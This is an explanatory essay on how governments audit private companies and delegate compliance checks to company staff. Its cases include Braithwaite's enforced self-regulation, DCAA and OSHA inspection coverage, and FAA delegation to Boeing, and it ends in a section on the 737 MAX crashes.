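# Government audits and delegated internal compliance in the oversight of private developers

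## Who checks a private developer, and what an audit is

Governments set rules for private companies in areas such as pollution, food, medicines, finance and, more recently, artificial intelligence. These rules have little effect unless somebody checks whether companies obey them. An audit is a structured check that ends in a judgement of whether a company's conduct, records or product meet a stated standard. A public authority can audit a company with its own staff. It can also require the company to check itself, and then review how well the company does so.

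Either way, the authority starts out knowing very little about what the company did, while the company already knows or can easily find out by asking its own people. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the Australian criminologist Braithwaite (1982) reports that one American drug company told its officers to answer only the questions asked and volunteer nothing during visits from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US food and medicines regulator. The company's own compliance staff could ask anyone anything and expect an answer.

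### The steps of an audit

An audit has five steps: setting the standard, obtaining access to the site and the records, collecting evidence, judging the evidence against the standard, and forcing a correction if the company falls short. For example, if a factory's permit allows it to release 10 kilograms of solvent vapour a day, a public body, the factory's own staff or an outside auditor can take any of these steps.

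| Step | Public body | Company's own staff | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | A legislature or agency fixes the limit | The company writes its own limit, sometimes for an agency to approve | A private standards body publishes one |
| Obtain access | Inspectors enter under a legal power | Staff already work there | The auditor enters where the contract allows |
| Collect evidence | Inspectors sample the stack and copy the logs | Staff read the meter every day | The auditor takes samples on agreed days |
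| Judge | The agency decides whether the factory broke the limit | The compliance unit reports a breach to senior management | The auditor signs a certificate or refuses to |
| Force a correction | The agency orders repairs or seeks a penalty | Managers repair the filter and discipline whoever ignored it | The auditor withholds the certificate |

Real systems divide the work among government, the company and outside parties. An agency may set the limit, the factory's staff may take the readings, and a private engineer may sign them off. A gap at any one step can undermine the others. A precise limit is little use if inspectors cannot enter the factory, and withholding a certificate only hurts the company if a customer or regulator requires one.

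### Four arrangements at one factory

In a direct government audit, an agency inspector goes to the factory, samples the stack and compares the reading with the 10-kilogram limit. The main advantage is that the inspector does not work for the factory. But each visit covers only one day. If the factory exceeds its limit on 30 of 250 working days, a visit on a random day has a 12% chance of falling on one of them, and a lower chance if the factory knows the date in advance. Few agencies have the staff to visit much more often.

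Delegated internal compliance means that the law or the regulator gives the factory's own staff the task of checking it against the public limit. Those staff read the meter on all 250 days. The agency then supervises them: it goes through their records, asks who can dismiss them, and now and then takes a sample of its own to see whether the numbers agree. The weak point is obvious enough, since the people who write down the readings draw their wages from the factory. (Many companies also have an internal audit unit, which tests the company's controls and reports to the board. A company can have one without any government involvement.)

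The factory can instead hire an outside auditor, a private body that is in principle independent, to test the stack and certify the result. A specialist firm may have seen hundreds of similar stacks. The public does not pay for the audit; the factory usually does, and it can choose another firm the next year.

Under self-regulation with no supervision, the factory sets its own limit, checks itself and answers to nobody outside. This can still do some good. If the solvent is expensive, for example, the factory has its own reason to stop the leak. Braithwaite judged that voluntary programmes stop many violations that cost the company money and others that are cost-neutral. They even stop some that are profitable in the short term, because a company may want its employees to take compliance seriously. In the remaining cases, which are the reason the public wants a rule, he thought companies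 would commonly ignore their compliance staff.

### Where supervised self-checking came from

Braithwaite combined older ideas into a proposal he called enforced self-regulation. Airlines, for instance, had long written operating procedures for new routes, which aviation authorities then approved and enforced. Under Braithwaite's proposal, the government would compel each company to write rules for its own circumstances. After citizens' groups had a chance to comment, an agency would approve the rules or send them back as too weak. The company would set up an independent compliance group to enforce the rules. Government inspectors would spend most of their time auditing that group and would occasionally make spot inspections of the plant. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence.

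The design depends on a reporting duty. Whenever management overruled the compliance group, the group's director would have to tell the agency, and failing to do so would be a crime. Braithwaite argued that, for most offences, managers would rather give way to the director than face the investigation and publicity that would follow a refusal.

He claimed that this would save public money, because industry would pay for most of the inspecting, and that it would produce more and better inspections. He cited the trade association for US securities dealers, which inspected 45% of its members in 1968, while the Securities and Exchange Commission inspected only 5.5% of non-member dealers in 1969. He also described an Australian subsidiary of an American drug firm. Its headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time, while the government health department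 sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning.

Insiders could also run checks that no government inspector could. One quality manager suspected that laboratory staff who found a weak drug sample would assume a testing error and record it as full strength. He slipped understrength samples into their work to see who reported them.

This evidence supports the claim about capacity better than the claim about results. The securities figures describe an association inspecting its members, not a company inspecting itself, and they count visits rather than violations found. The drug industry material comes largely from confidential interviews with executives, and Braithwaite says that the companies with strong compliance groups were among the more reputable ones. He also states that being more capable of checking does not make a company more willing to check.

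Readers of Braithwaite's drafts worried most about the independence of the compliance group. He proposed that its director report to the chief executive or to a committee of the board, and that compliance superiors, not plant managers, decide on its staff's pay and dismissal. He conceded that management could still punish people through budgets, travel approvals and office space, and that no design could remove every such threat. He also expected company lawyers to slip convenient provisions past the agency, and admitted that he had no satisfactory answer except that business finds ways around every system.

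A further objection was that agencies would be overwhelmed by the rulebooks they had to review. He had some data on this from US coal mines, which already submitted their own safety plans. Officials told him that most approvals took a couple of person-days, although an innovative plan could take thirty. About 90% of dust-control plans were agency questionnaires that the company had filled in. The short approval times are reassuring about workload but less so about the promise of tailored rules, because a standard form is quicker to approve.

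Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, reworked the proposal and gave it an economic rationale. A firm buys a part when that is cheaper than making it. Similarly, a government can subcontract rule-writing, monitoring or punishment to the regulated company wherever the company can do the job more cheaply. It can delegate any of these tasks without delegating the others. They also placed enforced self-regulation in the middle of a ladder of interventions, with voluntary self-regulation below it and detailed government command above it. An agency would move up the ladder when an industry performed badly and down when it performed well. The credible threat of moving up was supposed to deter companies from abusing the gentler arrangements.

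Ayres and Braithwaite were more careful than the 1982 article about what "saving" means. When a government orders a company to run tests that the government used to run, public spending falls, but the tests still cost money. They called this a hidden tax and warned that a legislature short of cash might choose it even where public inspection would be cheaper overall. They thought government inspectors would often be cheaper where firms are small, and also where much of an inspector's value lies in carrying good ideas from one firm to the next. Nursing homes met both conditions. They worried more that cooperation between agency and industry would turn into corruption or capture, in which the agency comes to serve the industry. As a remedy, they proposed giving public interest groups a formal place in the process.

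Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, ask when a government should use this approach. They classify rules by the stage at which each rule intervenes. A technology standard requires a factory to install a particular filter. A performance standard limits what comes out of its smokestack. Management-based regulation requires the factory to analyse its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow the plan. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe the government here as a "meta-regulator" that directs companies to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee how well they do it.

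Coglianese and Lazer argue that technology standards suit industries in which firms are similar and change slowly, and that performance standards suit harms the government can measure cheaply. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where neither condition holds. The factory with a meter on its stack does not need it, because a limit of 10 kilograms is enough. The risk that the solvent tank explodes is a better candidate, because an accident cannot be measured before it happens and every plant stores its chemicals differently.

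They expected savings mainly because companies know their own processes and so can find cheaper and better controls than an agency would prescribe. Whether companies will look for those controls, and then use them, depends on incentives, which Coglianese and Lazer set out in a small model. Let C<sub>p</sub> be the cost of planning and M the company's net gain from carrying out the plan. The company learns M only after planning; until then it has an expectation, E(M). The government can add an expected penalty (the penalty multiplied by the probability that it is imposed), P<sub>1</sub>, for failing to plan and another, P<sub>2</sub>, for planning but not acting. Four cases follow.

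- If E(M) > C<sub>p</sub> and M > 0, the company plans and acts without any mandate.
- If E(M) < C<sub>p</sub> but M > 0, a duty to plan is enough. Massachusetts relied on this when it required firms to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry them out. In one survey about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.
- If E(M) > C<sub>p</sub> but M < 0, the company studies the problem, dislikes the answer and shelves it, so the government has to enforce the carrying out.
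- If E(M) < C<sub>p</sub> and M < 0, the government has to enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer thought this the most common case.

If a regulator enforces only the implementation of plans, and not planning itself, companies may avoid planning. Suppose that planning has a 10% chance of uncovering a change worth $1 million to the company. The company's expected gain from what planning uncovers, E(M), is $100,000, and it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning uncovers something useful only to the public, which the regulator will force the company to do at a cost of $2 million. E(M) falls to minus $100,000, and the company prefers not to plan. If it has already planned, it has a reason to hide what it found.

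Coglianese and Lazer feared that companies would comply superficially and leave out hazards that only an insider could spot, and that agencies would lack the expertise to notice. Early results in US food safety partly supported this concern. New rules required meat plants to identify the points at which contamination could occur and to control them. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant, but when it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Despite the imperfect compliance, *Salmonella* in the meat it sampled fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after the rules came in. There was no comparison group, so the rules may not explain the whole decline.

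### Inspectors and prosecutors

An inspector looks for violations and mostly wants them to stop. In US coal mines, a designated miner examined the workings before each shift and recorded any hazards in a book. Federal inspectors read the book, cited the violations that still existed and, as Braithwaite describes it, ignored those the mine had already fixed.

To win a criminal conviction, a prosecutor has to prove the violation in court beyond reasonable doubt. Civil penalties usually require less proof. If the inspector measures 14 kilograms at the factory, that may be enough for a repair order, but in court the defence can ask who calibrated the instrument, what the permit meant by "a day" and, where the offence requires knowledge, which manager knew. Braithwaite concluded from his drug industry research that companies kept some records for internal use that assigned blame, and others for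 outsiders that obscured it. He expected internal enforcement to reach more offenders, partly because a company can discipline an employee without meeting the criminal standard of proof.

Braithwaite thought that enforced self-regulation would also help prosecutors. Precise rules leave less to argue about than a requirement that accounts be "true and fair", because a defendant can always find an eminent accountant to testify that they are. Prosecutors could also learn from the compliance director's report whom to subpoena. After a roof fall killed a miner, a mine official at the Vanhoose Coal Company received 60 days in prison for not following an approved roof-support plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive imprisoned for breaking rules that a company had written and a government had approved.

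If prosecutors can read everything that compliance staff write, the staff will write less. The FDA faced this problem in 1978, when it required drug-testing laboratories to have internal quality units. Companies argued that the units would stop being frank if inspectors could read their findings. The FDA agreed that its inspectors would not routinely ask for the findings, although a court could still ask for them. Braithwaite proposed a compromise in which the reports would stay secret as long as management followed the compliance group's advice. The agency would depend on the director to report when management stopped following it.

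### Training, deployment and internal deployment

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In training, the company runs a model over very large amounts of data on large clusters of specialised chips, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Deployment means putting the model to use, typically by offering it to customers through an app or a connection to their own software. Internal deployment is use of the model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Employees may, for example, have it write code or run experiments. An auditor who examines a model only at its public release sees neither its training nor any earlier use by employees.

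## How much government auditors can check

How many companies a public body can audit depends on its auditors' time. The number of audits it completes in a year equals its total auditor hours divided by the hours that one audit takes. Its coverage is the share of companies that those audits reach:

coverage = (auditors × hours per auditor) ÷ (hours per audit × companies)

Suppose an agency has 100 auditors who each spend 1,600 hours a year on audits, and each audit takes 400 hours. The agency can then complete 400 audits a year. If it oversees 4,000 contractors, it can audit 10% of them each year, and the average contractor waits ten years between audits.

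Audits also miss violations. If each audit finds half of the violations present, the detection probability (the chance that the agency finds a given violation within a stated period) is 10% × 50%, or 5% a year. The chance that a violation lasting five years goes undetected is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%, so the agency has about a 23% chance of finding it.

The five-year figure assumes that the agency picks companies afresh each year and that a second audit is as likely to find a violation as the first. The second assumption is often too optimistic. If auditors miss half of all violations because their method can't detect them, repeating the audit doesn't help. This hardly matters at 10% coverage, because few companies are audited twice within five years, but it matters a great deal when audits are frequent. Five yearly audits of the same company would find 97% of violations if each audit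 had an independent 50% chance of finding each one, but only 50% if the method could never detect the other half.

An agency that can't hire more auditors can shorten its audits. Cutting them to 200 hours doubles coverage to 20%, but if the shorter audits find only a fifth of the violations, the detection rate falls from 5% a year to 4%. Managers can easily count completed audits but not the violations that auditors missed. An agency that rewards its offices for the number of audits they complete will therefore tend to shorten them, which improves its statistics even if it detects fewer violations.

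### The Defense Contract Audit Agency

The US Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) checks what companies charge the Department of Defense (DoD). It does not audit safety, but it publishes detailed figures on its work, and other government bodies have examined that work closely. Under many defence contracts, the government reimburses a company's costs. The company submits a statement of those costs each year, and auditors check in an "incurred cost audit" whether they were reasonable, belonged to the contract and were of a kind the government pays for.

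The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) is large for a public inspectorate. In fiscal year 2008 it had about 3,600 auditors for roughly 10,000 contractors, according to *DCAA Audits* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress. GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2025) records a fall from 4,148 auditors in fiscal year 2018 to 3,504 in 2023. There were 3,469 in 2024. DCAA's *FY 2025 Management Discussion and Analysis* gives 3,778 authorised staff for fiscal year 2025, about 89% of them auditors, or some 3,360. DCAA says it now oversees about 9,000 contractors, so it has more than one auditor for every three contractors.

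Even so, auditors have time for only a limited number of audits. If each of the 3,469 auditors in 2024 had 1,600 hours, together they had 5.6 million hours. DCAA's *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025) lists 2,465 audit reports for that year, or about 2,250 hours per report. That overstates the length of an audit, since the same people also wrote 7,629 memos and advised contracting officers. But even half of 2,250 hours would be nearly three times the 400 hours in the example above.

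At the end of fiscal year 2011, DCAA had a backlog of more than 20,000 incurred cost audits, covering hundreds of billions of dollars in unsettled costs. Some of the cost statements dated from 1996. DCAA missed its target of clearing the backlog by 2016 but had largely cleared it by the end of fiscal year 2018.

DCAA managed this mainly by deciding not to audit most of the statements. Officials gave each one a risk level based on the money involved, known weaknesses in the contractor's accounting and the results of earlier audits. They audited the largest high-risk statements every year. They sampled 0.5 to 10% of the low-risk statements, which covered up to $99 million each, with the rate depending on size, and closed the rest with a memo. They also combined several years of one contractor's costs into a single audit. In January 2020 DCAA raised the threshold for a compulsory yearly audit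 of high-risk statements from $250 million to $1 billion.

In a law for fiscal year 2018, Congress required DoD to hire private accounting firms to help eliminate the backlog. The backlog was largely gone by the time the first firms received their orders in March 2019, so the firms can't have caused the reduction. They completed 485 of the 2,408 incurred cost audits finished from 2020 to 2023. GAO considers this one reason DCAA's staff could move to harder work, such as audits of contractors' business systems.

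In 2024, DCAA issued 530 incurred cost audit reports and 3,058 memos. The reports were 15% of the total but covered 76% of the costs ($193 billion of $256 billion). Sampling works here because defence spending is concentrated in a few companies and because a billing error usually grows with the size of the bill. It would work less well for a hazard that a small company can create as easily as a large one.

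A few audits are delayed by problems that more staff wouldn't fix. In 2024, 19 audits had been pending for over a year, 15 of them because of litigation with one contractor.

### When audits are done badly

Coverage figures also overstate how much is checked if the audits are poorly done. In a 2009 review, GAO examined 69 pieces of DCAA work from seven field offices and found serious deficiencies in 65 and lesser problems in the other four. Thirty-seven of the 69 were audits of contractors' internal controls, the procedures meant to keep a company's bills accurate. In 33 of those audits, the auditors had not done enough testing to support their conclusions.

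The auditors had often tested only two, three or five transactions. A federal audit manual that GAO used for comparison sets a minimum sample of 45 for this kind of test. If 5% of a company's transactions are wrong, a random sample of three has a 14% chance of including at least one error, while a sample of 45 has a 90% chance.

Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) auditors spent 530 hours supporting an audit of a research centre's billing system, although the centre had no billing system. At one of the largest contractors in Iraq, auditors drafted findings of eight significant deficiencies. After the company objected, supervisors told staff to delete some working papers and write new ones, and DCAA declared the accounting system adequate. An interim supervisor who had told an auditor to copy his predecessor's signature onto the new papers later became the region's quality assurance manager.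 Elsewhere, an auditor received a lower performance rating for testing too much and exceeding the budgeted hours.

GAO traced the problems to an emphasis on producing large numbers of audits. It also found that errors spread from one audit to the next because, once DCAA judged a contractor's controls adequate, its auditors treated the contractor as low-risk and did less testing, typically for two to four years. DCAA withdrew 80 audit reports in response to the review. GAO thought those reports had affected hundreds of other audits and contracting decisions.

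GAO did not draw a statistical sample. It chose offices that had given contractors mostly clean results, where one would expect to find weak audits, so the figure of 65 out of 69 is not an error rate for the whole agency. The review does show that government auditors can give way to the company they audit, even though it doesn't pay them. One told GAO that he had skipped detailed tests because "the contractor would not appreciate it".

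Private firms working for DCAA have had similar trouble. The DoD inspector general's *Evaluation of Incurred Cost Audits Performed by Non‑Federal Auditors* (2025) reviewed 16 of their audits and found that 11 did not fully comply with government auditing standards. Some lacked enough evidence for their conclusions, while others used inadequate samples or left work undocumented. DCAA disagreed, and GAO did not take a side. DCAA said that the audits were low-risk, that the evidence was sufficient even where the paperwork was poor, and that more supervision would cost money and cause delays.

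DCAA reports that it has since cut the hours for incurred cost audits by 25% by removing redundant steps, while losing staff to a government-wide resignation programme. It may lose more. DoD's budget request for fiscal year 2026 had about 48,400 fewer civilian posts than the year before, a cut of 5.9%, according to Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026).

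It is hard to tell from DCAA's results whether the shorter audits find as much. *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*, a summary of the agency's 2025 figures by the consultant Reynolds, gives savings of $1.80 per dollar spent on incurred cost audits, down from $3.50 in 2024. But DCAA records a saving only when a contracting officer acts on an audit, which can take years, so most of the drop probably reflects older audits.

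Auditors at the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) can question a cost, but the contracting officer decides whether the company has to give up the money. In 2024, officers upheld 31% by value of the incurred costs that auditors had questioned, and in 2025 they upheld 43%.

Audits may still save money that never appears as a finding. In 2024, contractors removed $4.2 billion from 1,229 cost submissions, against $760 million that DCAA questioned in its incurred cost reports and memos. DCAA presents the removals as evidence of deterrence, and some surely are, because a company that expects an audit has a reason to leave out doubtful costs. However, the total also includes costs that companies withdrew after an auditor challenged them, which is ordinary detection. DCAA doesn't report the two amounts separately.

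### Workplaces and nuclear plants

The US workplace safety inspectorate covers a much larger territory with fewer people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces in some states, and state agencies do so in the others. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* reports the latest yearly count by the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. In fiscal year 2025, 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors covered 12 million workplaces, or about 7,300 workplaces per inspector. Federal OSHA had enough inspectors to visit each workplace under its authority once every 191 years, compared with once every 84 years in 1991.

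The AFL-CIO, which campaigns for more inspectors, estimates that OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years, or about 0.5% of workplaces a year. If each inspection finds half of the violations, the chance of detecting a given violation is about 0.26% a year and 1.3% over five years. The actual chance varies widely because OSHA focuses on fatal accidents, employee complaints and dangerous industries, so an ordinary office may never be inspected.

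A legislature can try to guarantee inspection coverage by law. US law requires the mine safety agency to inspect every mine several times a year, but the agency doesn't have enough inspectors to do it, according to the same AFL-CIO report, which Common Dreams quotes.

Nuclear power plants are at the other end of the scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of civil nuclear power, began stationing resident inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It has long kept at least two at each site. They have offices at the plant and watch operations, tests and repairs as they happen. NRC rules require the plant's owner to give them immediate access, equivalent to a regular employee's, and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming.

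Two inspectors working 1,600 hours each can give one plant 3,200 hours a year, compared with an average of 40 for a contractor in the example at the start of this section. The NRC can provide this many hours because plant owners pay fees that cover most of its budget and because the United States has fewer than 60 nuclear power sites, though that is still more than the number of frontier AI developers.

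Stationing inspectors permanently at a plant has its own problems. Inspectors who spend years among the same people may start to see things as the plant's staff do, so the NRC has limited how long an inspector can stay at one site. They can also miss problems they don't know how to look for. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The plant had resident inspectors throughout. A 2004 GAO review concluded that the NRC should have caught the problem, and that its staff had seen signs of the leak without recognising how serious they were.

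DCAA also has resident auditors, and in 2024 about 130 of its roughly 220 offices were on contractors' premises. GAO's 2009 review found that DCAA auditors had helped one of the largest contractors write its billing procedures and then judged those procedures adequate. Working on site lets auditors see more, but it doesn't guarantee their independence.

### Whether inspections reduce harm

Inspectors tend to go where people have been hurt, so inspected workplaces usually look more dangerous than uninspected ones, and comparing the two understates how much inspections improve safety. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit overstates the improvement, because a year with an unusual number of accidents is likely to be followed by a better one anyway.

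Researchers could avoid both problems in California because its workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in high-hazard industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched each of 409 randomly inspected workplaces with a similar one that was eligible for inspection but not chosen, and compared how the two groups changed over time.

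Levine (2012) summarised the results for a congressional committee. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their workers' compensation costs were 26% lower. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or a company's chance of staying in business.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, though it has limits. The visits took place in dangerous industries, where there was more to fix. Inspections can also lead to fines, so the study can't separate the effect of advice from the effect of penalties. Injury claims are an imperfect measure of injuries, because employers might discourage workers from filing them after an inspection. The larger fall in costs is some reassurance that this doesn't explain the result, since expensive injuries are harder to hide than minor ones.

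The study measures the effect of an inspection on the workplace inspected. If federal OSHA inspects 0.5% of workplaces a year and the effect of each visit lasts five years, only about 2.6% of workplaces are affected by a recent inspection at any time. A 9% reduction in injuries at those workplaces would lower injuries across all workplaces by about 0.2%, if inspectors chose workplaces at random and inspections had no effect on other workplaces. To do much better, an inspectorate has to choose its targets well or influence companies it doesn't visit.

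### Making a small inspectorate go further

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a federal OSHA programme that listed workplaces with high injury rates and inspected some of them at random. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the following five years, a 9% fall, close to the California result. The researchers then used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting those workplaces instead.

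This estimate of what OSHA could have done is based on past data, and nobody has yet tested it by running the programme that way. The method also needs reliable records. OSHA drew up its lists from injury figures that employers reported themselves, and an employer who learns that a high figure brings an inspector has a reason to report a low one. Poor records misdirected auditors in the DCAA cases, where unsupported clean opinions led later auditors away from the companies concerned.

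Targeting also means that an agency rarely audits the companies it considers low-risk. At DCAA's lowest sampling rate of 0.5%, a contractor that submits one statement a year would be audited once every 200 years on average. A small random sample is still useful, because it is the only way for an agency to find out whether those companies really are low-risk.

An agency can also use a company's compliance record to decide how often to inspect it. *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (Harrington, 1988) tries to explain why most polluting plants in America seemed to comply most of the time, even though regulators seldom inspected them and often didn't fine the violators they found. In Harrington's model, the regulator inspects a lenient group of companies rarely and a target group often. A company in the lenient group that is caught breaking the rules moves to the target group,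 and it can return only after an inspector has found it in compliance.

Suppose the yearly chance of inspection is p<sub>1</sub> = 5% in the lenient group and p<sub>2</sub> = 50% in the target group, and an inspection always detects a violation if there is one. A company caught violating in the lenient group pays no fine but moves to the target group, where the fine, F, is $10,000. A target company that violates therefore faces an expected penalty of $5,000 a year. If compliance costs $20,000 a year, violating and paying the fine might seem sensible.

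But complying also buys the company a 50% chance of getting back to the lenient group, where it can violate for an average of 20 years before an inspector catches it. Let δ be the value today of a dollar next year, say 0.95. The most that the company will pay per year to comply while it is in the target group is

p<sub>2</sub>F × [1 + δp<sub>2</sub> ÷ (1 − δ + δp<sub>1</sub>)]

which comes to about $29,400, nearly six times the expected penalty. Harrington called this extra force "leverage". It comes from the difference between the groups, so it shrinks if the regulator treats the lenient group more strictly.

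The scheme produces some compliance, but much less than full compliance. The $20,000 company in the example complies only while it is in the target group, which is about one year in eleven, and breaks the rules in the other ten. On average the regulator inspects it about once every 11 years. If the regulator spread the same inspections evenly and charged the same fine, the expected penalty would be about $900 a year and the company would never comply. The scheme suits pollution that does its damage gradually, but it is poorly suited to a violation that could cause a disaster the first time it happens.

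Escalation applies the same idea to the severity of the response. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a ladder of regulatory arrangements for whole industries and a similar ladder of responses for a single company. The regulator starts with persuasion and a warning, moves on to fines and prosecution if the company doesn't improve, and can finally suspend or revoke its licence. Most cases should end near the bottom, where enforcement takes few resources, as long as the company believes that the regulator would impose harsher penalties. The NRC works roughly this way. It gives all plants a baseline level of inspection, adds inspections after serious findings, and in the worst case can order a reactor to shut down.

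A regulator that inspects a company once in 191 years can't escalate in response to how the company behaved last time. It also has to be willing to escalate. In a 2006 case, DCAA auditors had found six weaknesses in a large contractor's new billing system. They gave the company seven months to deal with them, dropped two that concerned internal audits and the monitoring of subcontractors, and reported the system as adequate. GAO thought the failure to monitor subcontractors should have counted as a significant deficiency. A regulator may also find it hard to impose its most severe sanctions when the government depends on the company's product and can't buy it elsewhere.

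Publicizing penalties can improve compliance at companies that inspectors never visit. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about employers facing penalties above a cutoff, which was around $40,000 in most regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares the effects of penalties just above and just below the cutoff. The violations were similar, but only those above the cutoff usually led to a press release. After a release, later inspections found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

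That is a very large effect for a page of text, and the study's design makes it more credible than most claims about shaming. The result applies most directly to penalties near the cutoff, though, and Johnson's evidence suggests that employers acted because they feared a reaction from workers. Publicity may do less where workers have little power to bargain or leave, or where no local newspaper picks up the story. OSHA also published when it proposed a penalty, before the employer could contest it, so a mistaken accusation could do damage that a later correction wouldn't undo. Publicity also depends on inspections, even if it multiplies their effect, because an inspector had to find a serious violation before OSHA could issue a release.

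## Delegating government inspection to a company's own staff

An agency that can't hire enough inspectors may be able to use the company's own employees instead. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this on a large scale, authorising employees of aircraft manufacturers to decide on its behalf whether an aircraft meets federal safety rules. These employees have more power than the compliance groups that Braithwaite proposed, because their findings count as the agency's own.

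### How the FAA delegates its work

An aircraft manufacturer needs three kinds of certificate. A type certificate approves a design, and a production certificate confirms that the company can repeatedly build aircraft to that design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate before it enters service. To approve a new design, somebody has to find that it complies with each of hundreds of detailed regulations.

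The FAA has delegated some of this work to companies since 1956. In 2005 it created a single programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and by November 2009 it had moved all the delegated companies into it. About 80 organisations held an authorisation in 2015. The system works in five steps:

1. The company writes a procedures manual, which sets out the tasks its ODA unit will perform and how it will choose the unit's staff. The FAA approves the manual and authorises the unit.
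2. The company appoints "unit members", who are usually its own employees.
3. For each new design, the company submits a certification plan. The FAA reviews the plan, keeps some items for its own engineers and leaves the rest to the unit.
4. The company's ordinary engineers produce tests and analyses. A unit member examines them and decides whether the design complies. In this role the law treats the member as independent of the company, although the company still pays the member's salary.
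5. The FAA supervises the unit through a yearly checklist, an audit every two years and the company's reports on its own audits. It can seek a civil penalty if the unit doesn't follow the manual.

Boeing has by far the largest oversight arrangement of this kind. More than 1,000 of its employees did work for the FAA, according to a 2024 report cited in Aviación al Día's *FAA extends program allowing Boeing to perform certain tasks* (2025). The FAA office that supervises them had 47 employees in 2021, World of Aviation reported. If each worked 1,600 hours a year, the office could give each Boeing employee doing FAA work about 75 hours of supervision a year. The true figure is lower because the office's engineers also do certification work themselves, though the Boeing employees may spend only part of the year on FAA tasks.

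### Supervision before the 737 MAX crashes

The inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT), who audits the FAA and the department's other agencies, gave the first warning about ODA in *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011). Under earlier forms of delegation, the FAA had approved each person who acted for it. Under ODA, companies could choose unit members without the FAA's approval, normally after a two-year trial period. Only three of the five FAA offices that the auditors visited checked a database of past performance before a company made an appointment.

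At one manufacturer, FAA engineers objected to a unit member who had found that an aircraft complied with fuel system rules. They thought he had ignored wording that made it clear the aircraft did not comply. The company disagreed, and temporarily suspended him only after nearly a year of discussion. Until then, he kept approving certification data for the FAA. The FAA removed him permanently only after the auditors' visit.

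FAA engineers also had new powers to enforce the procedures manuals but little training in how to use them. One engineer told the auditors that he had no enforcement responsibility.

Four years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) examined six companies, five of them chosen at random. Of the 159 FAA inspectors and engineers who supervised those companies, 70 had not completed the minimum number of inspections in fiscal year 2014. Many were confused about what the minimum was. The FAA's model for predicting how many staff it needed left out the Boeing office, which was the largest.

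One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 company employees who did manufacturing work for the FAA. He reviewed 9 of them that year, partly because he lacked the resources and travel budget for more. The inspector general's statistician thought almost 60 would be appropriate. That number comes from the usual formula for estimating a proportion. For a very large group, the sample needed is

n<sub>0</sub> = z<sup>2</sup>p(1 − p) ÷ e<sup>2</sup>

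where z is 1.645 for 90% confidence, e is the margin of error (here 10 percentage points) and p is the share of employees doing poor work, set at 50% as the most cautious assumption. This gives 68. For a group of N = 400, the sample shrinks to n<sub>0</sub> ÷ (1 + (n<sub>0</sub> − 1) ÷ N), or about 58.

A sample of 9 employees is too small to rely on, as were DCAA's tests of two or three transactions. If 5% of the 400 employees did poor work, a sample that size would probably include none of those 20, and even a sample of 58 would miss most of them.

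The FAA supervised company staff even less at supplier sites. The six companies had 411 people working at these sites on the FAA's behalf, including 101 abroad. The FAA reviewed 16 of the 411, none of whom worked abroad.

The FAA also spent much of its time on trivial matters. About half of the 123 findings from its audits of five companies were minor, such as a company's use of its marketing name on a technical document. In one case, the FAA and a company took over a year to resolve a finding about informal notes left in a project folder. Meanwhile, four self-audits by companies had recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure from the company, which could lead them to rush or compromise their work for the FAA. The FAA offices had no consistent way of using those self-audits.

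These figures measure how much the FAA checked. They show that it had little basis for judging whether the company units were doing their work properly, but they don't show how many unsafe decisions it missed.

The FAA had some success in finding violations by other means. By 2015 it had 13 open enforcement investigations against Boeing, many into known problems that the company had not fixed. The agency settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement. The initial payment was about 0.015% of Boeing's gross profits over roughly the period of the violations, which exceeded $80 billion, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

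### Information that did not reach the FAA

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

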